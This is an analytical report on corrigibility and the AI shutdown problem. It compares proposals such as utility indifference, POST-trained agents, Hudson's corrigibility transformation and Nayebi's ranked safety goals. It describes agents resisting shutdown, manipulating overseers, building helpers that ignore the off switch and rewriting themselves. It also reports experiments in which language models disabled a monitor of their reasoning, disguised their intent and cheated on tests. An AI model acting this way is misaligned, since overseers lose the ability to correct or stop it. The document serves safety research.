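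This test applies Lakatos's idea of a progressive programme to designs. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* provides a test case unrelated to shutdown. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who seem to be 18 or over, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It gets a reward of 1 for each drink it sells to a wearer, and loses 1 if it asks for identification or if human staff, who check 1% of people, find that it made a mistake. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young has an expected reward of about 0.99, so the robot gives one to everybody.

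The paper describes two repairs. One makes the drink reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. The other uses the causal approach and bases the drink reward only on customers the staff happen to check. Under either repair, the robot serves people only if it believes they are adults. This counts in favour of the general diagnosis, which explains a failure in a quite different setting. However, the first repair transfers less well to shutdown. If the agent responded only to whether people would have pressed the button under some default policy, they couldn't use the button to control what it actually does.

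### Is the narrow problem solved?

In 2025, MIRI still presented the problem of switching between two goals as unsolved. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* imagines a computer scientist who proposes "some other clever idea" after the first attempts fail. MIRI replies that the idea amounts to making the AI believe nobody can ever press the button. The AI would then have a reason to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback. This is the same problem as in the coin example, with a frightened user in place of the arm.

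The reader who proposed the example of Bob and Alice says that the narrow problem is fully solved, and wonders why MIRI treats it as open. Bob's payment does avoid the coin problem. If the device calculates the compensation after the coin has landed tails, it compares what the agent would get with and without a press in that case. The agent would have got nothing without a press, so it gets nothing with one, and building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. MIRI's reply to its imaginary computer scientist therefore doesn't cover every clever idea. Holtman's payment works the same way, and Holtman claims to satisfy all five desiderata.

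The two sides are partly counting different things. MIRI asks for everything in the table's first column.

| Requirement | Bob and Alice | Holtman's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its goal after a press | Yes | Yes |
| Has no reason to prevent or cause a press | Yes | Yes, on stated assumptions |
| Keeps the switch if it can rewrite itself | Not addressed | Yes, unless someone offers a large enough bribe |
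| Builds only helpers that obey the button | Not addressed | Usually, with an added penalty |

MIRI also regards the button as a stand-in for the more general question of how an AI could incorporate one more yes-or-no answer from people into its preferences without manipulating the answer or removing the machinery that uses it. Solving the button problem may leave that question open. But MIRI posed the button problem as the simplest version, so a partial solution would still be progress.

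The disagreement over helpers was sharpest in the comments on *A shutdown problem proposal*, a later construction that also uses do(). Its author, John Wentworth, spent about an hour on Holtman's paper and concluded that it "basically doesn't work". He argued that before the button is pressed, Holtman's agent acts as though it will pursue its old goal forever, so it has no reason to build successors that anyone can shut down. He expected to find a mistake in the proof to the contrary, but could only guess where it was. A defender of Holtman replied that the simulated agent doesn't build a helper that resists shutdown when given the option, and offered to program any counterexample Wentworth could specify.

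Wentworth's argument holds for the agent with the payment alone, and the defender's answer holds for the agent with the added penalty. The remaining question is whether the penalty is part of the solution or a patch. Wentworth complains that the paper adds "not-very-generalizable-looking patches" whenever it finds a new failure. The defender concedes that the constant penalties are unsatisfying, but thinks the paper explains well why a sufficiently hostile environment would require an unlimited penalty.

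The bombs may also be a problem for Holtman. He proves that, apart from the added penalty, his agent behaves before a button press exactly like an agent with only the old rewards. Such an agent wouldn't stop after a press, and if it predicted that people would then attack it, it would have a reason to prevent the attack. Holtman warns that the compensating reward doesn't remove any separate reason to interfere, so this limits his guarantee but doesn't contradict his proof.

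It is also unclear whether bad bets should count as a failure. A commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* suspects that MIRI would reject any agent that acts on false beliefs, because a shutdown fix shouldn't make the agent less capable. The fifth desideratum, that the agent should otherwise maximise U_N, can support this reading. Another commenter expects corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways and doesn't think bad bets necessarily rule out a design.

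On this record, the versions that treat a press as evidence fail the fifth test. The versions that compare a press with no press in the same situation pass if the problem is only to switch goals without giving the agent a new reason to touch the button, but not yet if the solution must also cover helpers. Holtman's agent chooses obedient helpers because of a penalty that the idea of indifference doesn't suggest.

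### What a clean record is worth

Some constructions have no known counterexamples because few people have looked for any. Suppose nine out of ten proposals of this kind have a fatal flaw, and each careful reader has a one in five chance of finding it. If three readers find nothing, the chance that the proposal is flawed is still about 82%. If twenty find nothing, it is about 9%. The chance is higher if all twenty learned the subject from the same few papers and check for the same mistakes.

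Few people have looked for counterexamples to proposed solutions to the shutdown problem. MIRI ran some workshops, whose participants included a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but admits that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. Even simple examples can go wrong. The post on stable actions gave a supposedly stable policy for the ten-step game, worth 5, but its author found while discussing it in the comments that another policy scored 6 against it. Holtman's simulations are a real test, but their designer chose the situations. They are also written in Awk, an old text-processing language that the defender advises others not to build on.

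The same shortage of effort weakens the case for pessimism, because the failure of a few people to solve a problem is only modest evidence that it is hard. One commenter on MIRI's text says that research advanced enough to justify MIRI's confidence would look something like twenty papers, each studying a different setting with weaker assumptions, proving which approaches are impossible, and describing every way around the proofs. If a construction survived that much work, we could rely on its record.

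## Where the criteria conflict and how to weigh them

A construction sometimes passes one of the five tests for the same reason that it fails another. The robot in the off-switch game defers because people's decisions are informative, which gives its deference a good derivation, but it stops deferring when it has nothing left to learn. A better design might avoid such a conflict if it only reflects the designs people have tried so far, but no design will avoid a conflict that follows from the definitions.

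### Does good reasoning lead away from deference?

Under orthodox theory, an agent with almost any ordinary goal has some reason to resist shutdown. Yudkowsky goes further, calling deference "anti-natural". He thinks the idea of corrigibility is probably simpler than human values as a whole. But he also thinks training on labelled examples is unlikely to produce it, because almost any detailed way of thinking well leads an agent away from deferring. If he is right, corrigibility will tend to do badly on the first test, because a better theory of agency would make deference harder to derive.

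His argument relies partly on analogies. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but people who understand this don't feel obliged to reproduce. He also imagines children brought up to have great respect for an alien that eats babies. He doesn't expect that respect to make them defer to the alien in everything as they become more intelligent and think harder about their own values.

Harms disputes the premise about goals. Most goals in these arguments concern how the world turns out, but a utility function can also score how it got there. It can rank histories in which the agent accepts a correction that people freely chose above histories in which it ignores or manipulates them. An expected utility maximiser with that function would defer without violating any axiom. The naive combination of U_N and U_S passed the first test for a similar reason. It is then hard to define "freely chose"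 so that a clever agent can't satisfy the definition by manipulation.

So derivation doesn't logically have to conflict with deference. Yudkowsky is predicting what training will produce, and the children in his example already have human values that compete with their respect for the alien. An agent with no other values might behave differently, but nobody knows how to train one.

### An impossibility proof

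A narrower version of the conflict does follow from logic. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* concerns two conditions that designers might reasonably want an agent to satisfy. Applied to a button press and U_N, they are:

1. Weak indifference. If action A has a higher expected U_N than action B given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers A. This means it won't give up utility just to change the chance of a press.
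2. Sane pure bets. If A and B lead to the same chance of a press, and A has the higher expected U_N overall, the agent prefers A.

The proof shows that no agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without having circular preferences. Its example involves two countries at war and a courier who carries bets, but a commenter suggests a way to translate it into a choice about shutdown. The agent can alarm people, which makes them 90% likely to press the shutdown button, or reassure them, which makes them 10% likely to press it. It can also start a long project, which is valuable only if the button isn't pressed, or do easily interrupted work, which is valuable only if it is. There is an extra penalty of 0.1 if the agent combines the long project with reassurance, because it has to show people that it is safe, or the easily interrupted work with alarm, because it has to go out of its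 way to look dangerous.

| Action | U_N without a press | U_N with a press | Chance of a press | Expected U_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm people, long project | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alarm people, interruptible work | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reassure people, interruptible work | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reassure people, long project | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The action in the second row has the same chance of a press as the action in the top row and a higher expected U_N, so an agent that makes sane pure bets prefers it. The third action is better than the second by 0.1 whether or not there is a press, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer the third. The fourth has the same chance of a press as the third and a higher expected U_N, so the agent should prefer the fourth. But the top action is better than the fourth by 0.1 whether or not there is a press, so the agent's preferences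 form a cycle.

The same kind of example exists for any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another, so a designer has to give up one of three things.

Giving up non-circular preferences is the least attractive choice, since the agent might pay a small fee for each of the four moves and end up where it began. Giving up weak indifference leaves an ordinary expected utility maximiser, such as the robot in the off-switch game, which will influence the button whenever that is worthwhile. Utility indifference instead gives up sane pure bets, so an agent built that way would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely.

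Incomplete preferences don't avoid the problem. Suppose a press leads to a short history and no press leads to a long one. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and gives the two lengths equal weight adds the two U_N columns, so it scores the top row at 1 and the second row at 0.8. It chooses the top row, even though the second row has eight times the expected value and the same chance of a press.

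Replacing weak indifference with plain indifference, on the grounds that weak indifference is too strong, doesn't remove the circle. Plain indifference means that if two actions are equally good given a press and equally good given no press, the agent doesn't mind which it takes. The proof also shows that an agent with transitive preferences that satisfies this condition and makes sane pure bets must satisfy weak indifference too.

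It isn't clear that we should want sane pure bets. The same commenter imagines an AI that uses medicine to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies, or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes people love the AI. The chance of a button press is close to zero in both cases, and the virus scores higher on U_N, so an agent that always makes sane pure bets would release it.

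*An Impossibility Proof* recommends looking for designs that break one of the conditions in clear, limited ways. Every construction that aims at indifference will make some bad bets, so a bad bet is not enough reason to reject one. The judgment should depend on how much the agent can lose and whether anyone could exploit the weakness. The paperclip bet is a serious problem by this standard, because nothing limits the loss.

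### How much should a working button cost?

The third test is whether an agent will keep its shutdown behaviour, and the fifth desideratum is that it should otherwise maximise U_N. Soares and colleagues noticed a tension between these aims. Maintaining the button takes time and effort that could go towards maximising U_N, and under utility indifference the agent won't spend any on the button.

Whether the conflict is unavoidable depends on what "otherwise" means. If the agent must act exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button, it can't accept even a tiny loss of U_N to make its machinery respond to the button. Soares and colleagues say that this requirement directly conflicts with preserving shutdown behaviour. If the agent only has to maximise U_N after making reasonable efforts to keep the button working, the two aims are compatible, but somebody has to decide which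 efforts are reasonable.

An agent should not put protecting its shutdown button above everything else. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone presses the button and a 1 in 100 chance that the agent's machinery won't stop when told to, an outcome worth −1,000. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1. If each check uses resources worth 0.1 and halves the chance of a fault, the first check saves 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. An agent that weighs the benefit of each check against the resources it uses stops after three, but an agent that must protect the button above everything else never stops, because another check always helps a little.

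This calculation relies on the agent's own estimate of how likely a press is, and an overconfident agent will think a press unlikely. If it puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, the whole expected loss falls to 0.01 and even one check isn't worthwhile. An agent that is confident and wrong would therefore neglect the button when people most need it.

Designers could have the agent use their estimate instead of its own when it decides how much effort to put into the button. This would be a hand-set number of the kind the second test is meant to detect, and it might differ from the estimate the agent uses for everything else. But it wouldn't need to be exact, since quadrupling it from 0.05 to 0.2 only raises the number of checks from two to four. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a button that works, and the estimate is much less fragile than the fixed value of shutdown in the naive combination.

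### The cost of not caring about length

POST has no compensation term, but Thorstad argues that it performs poorly as a result, a kind of loss he calls a "safety tax". His example uses a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. The game lasts two steps unless the agent moves onto a button that extends it to five, which is long enough to collect both coins on the board. Agents trained in the usual way often learn to press the button. An agent that satisfies POST chooses at random between two steps and five, then collects as much as it can in that time.

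Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps or two coins in five. If it chooses each length half the time, it averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 2. If the five-step game yielded 100 coins instead, the averages would be 50.5 and 100. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit as the longer game becomes more rewarding. With two lengths chosen equally often, the loss can't exceed half of what is available, but with more lengths it can.

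Thorstad compares an agent that satisfies weak indifference to someone who decides not to pay tax because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid. This reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores its effect on the chance that the button is pressed. It is a bad way to think about tax, but an agent that did count its effect on the chance of a press would have a reason to change that chance.

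Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave like this. They measured performance with Usefulness, a score from Thornley et al.'s earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. For each length the agent chooses, the score divides what the agent collected by the most it could have collected in that time. In the gridworld with two coins, the POST agent scores 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1, the same as the agent that always collects both. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they don't use it because an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer histories, which POST forbids.

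Their training method puts the agent in the same situation many times without letting it remember what it did before. For each run, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coins collected and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The current run is number i, k is the number of lengths available, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run start out worth as much as a perfect long one. The other factor reduces the reward for repeating a length.

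For example, let λ be 0.9, the value Cullen and colleagues used for the gridworlds. If two lengths are available and an agent chose the long history in its first two runs, its reward on the third run is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long history again and by about 1.11 if it switches. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, it can't deliberately alternate, so it learns to choose at random. Somebody picked λ, but it doesn't have to balance one incentive exactly against another. For any λ between 0 and 1, the policy that earns the most reward divides its choices evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible at each.

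An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that agents trained with this reward scored 0.742 on Usefulness in gridworlds they hadn't seen in training, under both of the learning algorithms tried. Agents trained in the usual way scored 0.667 and 0.635. These agents did better on the training gridworlds, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random may keep an agent from fitting the training examples too closely. The results are encouraging, but they don't answer Thorstad, because Usefulness gives no credit for choosing a length that lets the agent collect more.

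The update also covers four language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. Cullen and colleagues reran this part of the study after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier results. In the new tests, each model chose when it would be shut down and how well to do a task. A second score measures how evenly a model divides its choices between two lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. A split of 80 to 20 scores about 0.72. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 after the new training and at most 0.06 after ordinary training. Their Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

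Other prompts tested whether a model would accept lower scores to influence when it is shut down. In one, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can write a program that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this takes time and lowers the two scores to 1 and 7. Writing the program raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. A neutral model should still refuse, because it would score lower whether shutdown came early or late. Compared with ordinary training, the new training reduced the share of answers in which models accepted lower scores to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. When the expected gain was small, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. The training changed behaviour on a kind of problem the models hadn't trained on, but the results fall well short of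 showing that a model would leave its shutdown alone when it had something important to gain.

The model loses 0.4 points out of 5.5 (about 7%) by refusing here. That is a smaller loss than in Thorstad's gridworld, where the agent can fix for certain how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues compare a neutral agent in the wider world to a person who is sure that nothing they do can affect when they will die, but who could still do good work. If more time would be valuable, the agent's users can leave it running, which takes some of their attention but keeps the decision with them.

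By definition, an agent that satisfies POST can't always collect the most coins when a longer game allows it to collect more. Hand-tuning a design doesn't avoid this kind of loss. Bob's payment was tuned to remove any interest in the button, and he still arrived at the cathedral nine minutes later than he could have. The impossibility proof shows that any agent with weak indifference and non-circular preferences must sometimes choose the worse of two actions that leave the chance of a press unchanged. Indifference causes the loss, whether or not the indifference comes from a compensation term. The off-switch game needs no tuning and involves no such loss, but its robot isn't indifferent.

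### Repairs and curve fitting

A construction can survive every known counterexample if its designers add a term for each one. Curve fitting carries the same danger. Suppose four measurements, made at times 1 to 4, are 1, 2, 3 and 5. The best straight line misses them slightly and predicts 6 at time 5. A cubic curve passes through all four and predicts 9. Its perfect fit is no reason to trust its forecast, because some cubic will pass through any four measurements made at different times.

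The comparison is imperfect because counterexamples, unlike measurements, usually don't contain errors. A statistician may ignore a point slightly off the line, but if an agent really would build an arm to press its own button, keeping the formula simple doesn't justify leaving the fault in. Simplicity is useful here mainly for judging how a construction will handle cases nobody has considered yet.

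Two penalties that designers chose separately add more complexity to a theory than a thousand numbers that follow from one rule. For example, with ten steps and two possible observations at each, utility indifference needs more than a thousand corrections, one for each partial history, but a single formula generates them all.

The commenter on the impossibility proof offers a repair that is easy to write down. The agent calculates its expected U_N if the button were set to unpressed and its expected U_S if it were set to pressed, then adds the two, using weights that reflect how worried the designers were at the start about needing to shut it down. This combines the fixed weights that Arbital called a hack with the do() operation that fixed the coin example. The commenter thinks it handles every counterexample they have met, including the asteroid, but accepts they may have missed some.

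The repair may miss the example with the bombs, in which people attack the agent if they try to press the button and it doesn't work. When the repaired agent imagines the button as unpressed, people may still be trying to press it, so the agent again has a reason to manipulate them. The repair is short and removes a family of failures, but so far it has been tested mainly on the cases that inspired it. A fairer test would be to design a repair using half the known counterexamples and try it on the rest.

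Repairs don't have to make a theory longer. Copernicus removed a special rule by rearranging the whole system, and do() deals with several counterexamples at once. But the impossibility proof shows that no extra term can remove a certain kind of counterexample. If a designer claims that an agent will never give anything up to influence the button and will also bet sensibly, the evaluator can give the agent the four choices in the table and find out which claim is false. Adding another penalty will only move the failure elsewhere, so the designer would do better to decide which condition they are willing to break.

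### One principle or many safeguards

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a more ambitious aim than removing incentives one by one. It would be better to build an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers do, along the lines of "I am incomplete and there is an outside force trying to complete me". The agent would suspect that its calculations might be mistaken in ways it couldn't detect, so it would check with people before doing anything drastic, even when the expected utility looked very high.

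Ordinary uncertainty about goals doesn't produce this attitude, because an uncertain agent may take its programmers apart to learn what it needs and then carry on without them. A humble agent would have to allow that its whole method of learning from the programmers may be wrong, and nobody has worked out how to express that except as one more uncertainty to average over.

The hope is that such humility has a simple core. Human values are complicated and particular to us, but aliens who wanted to build a correctable AI might need the same principle as we do, and so might an AI building another AI. If someone found that principle, all the properties of corrigibility might follow from it, which would satisfy the first test extremely well.

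Arbital advises against relying on the central principle alone. Unless the principle were simple enough to formalise and check, developers would have to train it into the system, and it is hard to see how they could test it well enough. An AI might seem corrigible while less capable than people, then interpret the principle differently when it became more intelligent. The AI should therefore also have specific safeguards, such as a suspend button it wants to keep and a habit of conservative planning. The central principle could serve as a second line of defence.

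Harms's proposal to make corrigibility the agent's only goal is almost the opposite, since it rules out other basic goals that the agent might protect from correction. For example, developers might train an AI to care about obeying copyright law for its own sake. If they later decided that this rule was a mistake, the AI might resist the change. An AI that cared only about corrigibility would follow the rule because the people in charge wanted it to, and would stop when they changed their minds.

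Harms also thinks an agent's deference shouldn't be based on its belief that it is flawed. That belief might be false, or become false as the agent improves, and the agent would then have no basis for deferring. Harms would rather have the agent value its relationship with the people it answers to, whatever it believes about its own reliability.

A single goal has a serious drawback, which Harms accepts. If the people in charge asked a purely corrigible AI to build a biological weapon, it would check several times that they understood the consequences and then build the weapon. A separate rule against such weapons would prevent this, but it would be another goal that the AI might defend against correction.

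The two positions disagree only about safeguards within the agent's own motives. Harms supports many safeguards outside the agent's goals, including isolated computers, several independent off switches, attempts to read the AI's thoughts, and a deliberately slow pace of development. Suppose a central principle fails 20% of the time on its own, and adding particular motives raises that to 30% because they interfere with it. If those motives prevent four out of five of the resulting disasters, disaster occurs only 6% of the time, and they are well worth adding. But adding them makes matters worse if an agent whose central principle has failed can always get around them, because disaster then occurs 30% of the time.

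We can't settle by logic which of these cases we are in. The first is more likely for systems with limited abilities, where Arbital's advice seems right. As systems get better at finding ways around their other motives, Harms's argument becomes stronger, but so does the objection that nobody can test whether the central principle will hold.

### Weighing the tests

Before comparing designs, the evaluator should account for any conflicts that are logically unavoidable. Every indifferent agent makes some bad bets, and every agent that keeps its shutdown button working gives up some U_N when doing so takes effort. Designers should say what they chose to sacrifice and how large the loss can become. It is unfair to mark one design down for a loss that all its rivals share.

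The weight of each test depends on the purpose. When researchers want to understand agency, as Soares and colleagues did, derivation deserves the most weight. The second test also helps, because a number chosen by hand often marks something nobody understands yet. A construction can fail the other tests and still be valuable if researchers understand why it fails. Utility indifference doesn't preserve shutdown behaviour, but working out why taught researchers that compensating an agent for a shutdown-button press can also leave it indifferent to what happens afterwards. In a toy model, poor performance hardly matters, and neither does an assumption that would be false in practice, as long as the researchers state it.

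For a system that people plan to deploy, reflective stability and robustness to unforeseen situations should be requirements that strengths elsewhere can't offset. If an AI can write software and its corrigibility construction gives it no reason to make that software obey the shutdown button, an elegant derivation doesn't make up for this. Hand-tuning is more acceptable, as long as the safe range is wide and engineers can check that the system stays inside it. Performance also becomes important, because users will be tempted to switch if a safe design is much less useful than an unsafe one.

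How much derivation matters in deployment depends on what engineers can test. Consider a forklift with a crude shutdown routine, no network connection and no ability to change its own code. If it has stopped correctly in 10,000 independent trials under realistic conditions, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, and its owners don't need a theory of agency to use it. The same 10,000 trials would be much weaker evidence about an AI that runs a data centre and may later gain access to its shutdown routine, because it wouldn't have had that access in any of the trials. If its first failure could also be irreversible, its operators would need some reason besides the trials to expect the routine to keep working.

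## Two recent proposals judged from start to finish

The five tests grew partly out of arguments about older constructions, so this section tries them on two newer ones. Hudson's corrigibility transformation (October 2025) turns almost any goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks four safety goals above the agent's task.

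### How the corrigibility transformation works

In Hudson's running example, an agent wants to reach a target tile. The direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables such requests. Let reaching the target be worth 10, let the detour to the button cost 1, and let the tile trigger a request half the time. An agent that has to obey every request expects 5 from the direct path and 9 from pressing the button first, so it presses the button. The transformation changes this in four steps:

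1. The agent gains the ability to refuse requests at no cost. The direct path is now worth 10 if it refuses, so the detour is a waste of time.
2. The agent becomes myopic, meaning that it cares only about its immediate reward. To keep it useful, the designers set that reward to the total that the original goal could expect from the action.
3. The agent receives this reward as though it were going to refuse, whatever it decides about requests.
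4. It receives a small bonus, δ, for accepting them.

With a bonus of 0.1, the four possible choices score as follows.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The reward for action a in situation s is Q(s, a₀), plus a bonus δ if the agent accepts requests. Q is the expected total reward under the original goal, and a₀ is a combined with a refusal. The agent therefore takes the direct path and accepts. It gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

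Hudson calls a goal corrigible if making it certain to survive every update sent through designated channels would not change the best actions. The transformed goal provably meets this definition. Until the first request arrives, the agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. No other corrigible goal could do better if updates never took effect. People can also interrupt the agent partway through an action.

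The proofs assume that the original goal places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. They also assume, much as Holtman's proofs do, that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not its goal. In an earlier post, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson also says that the agent should follow causal decision theory.

An extension lets the agent refuse updates to its helpers and successors as well, and calculates the agent's reward as if it uses this power. A corrigible helper is then as valuable to the agent as an incorrigible one, so a penalty for creating incorrigible agents doesn't reduce its performance. The penalty has to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest total rewards the agent could expect. If these are 100 and 0, the penalty must be more than 100. The designers also need a complete list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson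 assumes that they have one, and suggests that for now it could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

### What the experiments found

Hudson first tested the idea in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. Each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent had pressed a button to disable that tile. The agent was meant to disable the undesignated tile and obey the designated one.

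Hudson trained each of five kinds of agent 64 times. With both tiles working, the transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the tile allowed. Ordinary agents, and agents with an added reward for shutting down, did so in 6% to 9% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse a request never received and accepted one, and in 62.5% of runs they pressed the button that disabled the designated tile.

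In a second gridworld, agents picked fruit. Picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted almost as often when fruit was plentiful (96%), but less often when it was scarce (74%). Ordinary agents accepted in about 5% of runs.

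The third experiment used three language models and 64 programming problems whose tests the models could pass only by cheating. A monitor read the models' reasoning and would block their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to 0.1%. They cheated slightly more often than before, which is consistent with pursuing the original goal.

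These last results are hard to interpret. The new prompt included an explicit instruction not to disable the monitor, so the models may simply have followed it. The new prompt also left out a phrase that had made avoiding detection part of the goal, which could explain why the models stopped disguising their reasoning. Hudson expects training to teach the goal more robustly than a prompt, but hasn't yet tried such training with language models.

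### Judging the transformation

**Derivation.** Hudson's reward makes a special case of updates. Taking the direct path and accepting requests is worth 5 under the original goal, but the agent receives 10.1 for it. Someone who had never heard of the shutdown problem would have no reason to reward an agent as though it had made a different choice.

Hudson does show that part of the design isn't arbitrary. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, any goal that lets people interrupt it must reward the choice of an action and not its consequences. This explains the form of the reward if we want people to be able to interrupt the agent, but it doesn't give the agent its own reason to want to be interruptible. The transformation therefore fails this test unless, as with utility indifference, we accept neutrality about updates as a proper aim in itself.

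**Hand-tuning.** The bonus can be 0.1 or 1,000 without changing the agent's choice, so nobody has to tune it. Errors in the agent's forecasts also don't affect its decision to accept, because the same forecast appears in the rewards for accepting and refusing. They can still affect which path it takes. If the agent undervalues the direct path by more than 1, it will press the button.

In a footnote, Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when it gives up nothing by doing so, so the people who build the update channels must ensure that the agent has to give up at least a little to disrupt them. The transformation passes if they can do this and the amount the agent gives up is larger than its forecasting errors.

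**Reflective stability.** The agent might consider rewriting itself to pursue the original goal directly. Its reward is already calculated as if it will pursue that goal and refuse updates, so it gains nothing from the rewrite, and any effort involved is a reason not to do it. But if the new code also ran faster, raising the value of the direct path from 10 to 10.2, the agent would prefer to rewrite itself.

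Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal to get a more generous reward, because the reward comes after it chooses an action and before it carries the action out. The proof doesn't cover rewriting the goal in a way that helps with the original task. Hudson's suggested list of forbidden helpers has a similar gap. It covers neural networks trained on an incorrigible goal, so it would miss a simple program that runs a crane and ignores the shutdown button. The transformation passes if removing it always hurts performance on the original goal and the list of forbidden helpers is complete.

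**Unforeseen situations.** If blocking requests makes the task harder, the agent has no reason to block them, even by a method nobody has thought of. Designers therefore don't have to list every method, which is an advance on penalizing particular ones.

A problem arises when a useful action also blocks requests. For example, a shortcut worth 10.5 might cross the cable that carries shutdown requests. The agent takes the shortcut, breaks the cable and collects its bonus for accepting requests that can no longer arrive. Its goal is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, because the shortcut would be the best route even if updates changed nothing. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect and suggests adding incentives to act conservatively. Without them, the transformation passes only if no useful action damages the update channel.

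**Counterexamples.** A commenter on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objects that the agent would need a lot of experience refusing updates to estimate the value of refusing, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replies that a pretrained model would need much less experience, and that training outside a simulation is difficult for any method.

The commenter also doubts that future AI systems will follow causal decision theory. An agent that doesn't might cooperate with its earlier and later selves, which would undermine its myopia. Hudson expects training to favour causal decision theory and suggests training for it explicitly if necessary, but worries that this wouldn't be robust. Another objection is that trained models don't necessarily pursue their rewards. Hudson answers that models without goals have less reason to resist updates, and that the transformed rewards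 would still reinforce accepting them.

None of these objections is a counterexample to the theorem. The following counterexample is new to this report. Suppose that when the agent refuses a shutdown request, there is a 0.5 chance that people cut its power, which isn't a designated channel. The chance of a request on the direct path is also 0.5, so taking that path and refusing is worth only 7.5. Pressing the button is still worth 9. With the bonus, the transformed rewards are 7.6 and 9.1, so the agent presses the button to prevent a request that it would have accepted.

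*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* suggests that an agent will have less reason to fear undesignated shutdowns if it expects people to try the designated channels first. That doesn't help here, because the reward is calculated as if the agent has already refused. The failure resembles the earlier example in which people attacked an agent with bombs when its button didn't work.

A natural repair is for the designers to calculate the value of refusing as though nobody would react to the refusal. This follows from Hudson's own first step, in which refusing is supposed to carry no penalty. If the designers can do this, the transformation passes the fifth test, but passing is weak evidence until more people have looked for counterexamples.

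### Five goals in order

Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is the sole author of the ranked-goals proposal. A revised version appeared in the proceedings of a machine ethics workshop held in January 2026. It uses a variant of the off-switch game in which the agent can also send the human a message. The agent has five goals, in descending order of importance:

1. Deference: it gets +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
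2. Access to the switch: it loses up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses up to 1 for changing how achievable a range of other goals are.
5. The task: it gets between −B and B, depending on how well the task goes.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight, α₁ to α₅, and maximises the total. The weights must decrease from first to last and satisfy three further conditions:

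- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest non-zero impact penalty the agent can incur. In the most favourable case, c is 1. If B is also 1, weights of 200, 102, 101, 100 and 1 meet all the conditions. The worst the agent can do while waiting is to lie, have a large impact and fail at its task, which scores 200 − 101 − 100 − 1 = −2. The best score it can get by acting without approval is −200 + 101 + 1 = −98, so no task reward can make acting without approval better than waiting.

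Nayebi proves that for a single decision, an agent following the best policy always waits, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, this agent waits no matter how confident it is or how often the human makes mistakes. If the human also switches it off whenever that looks better than letting it continue, and switching it off is acceptable to begin with, the agent does the human no harm on average.

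Another theorem covers agents that have learned their goals imperfectly. With the weights above, the chance of a violation is at most about 0.03 times the sum of the agent's planning error and four times the error in its weighted total. To guarantee a chance below 1% with perfect planning, the error in that total has to be below about 0.08, on a scale where deference alone is worth 200.

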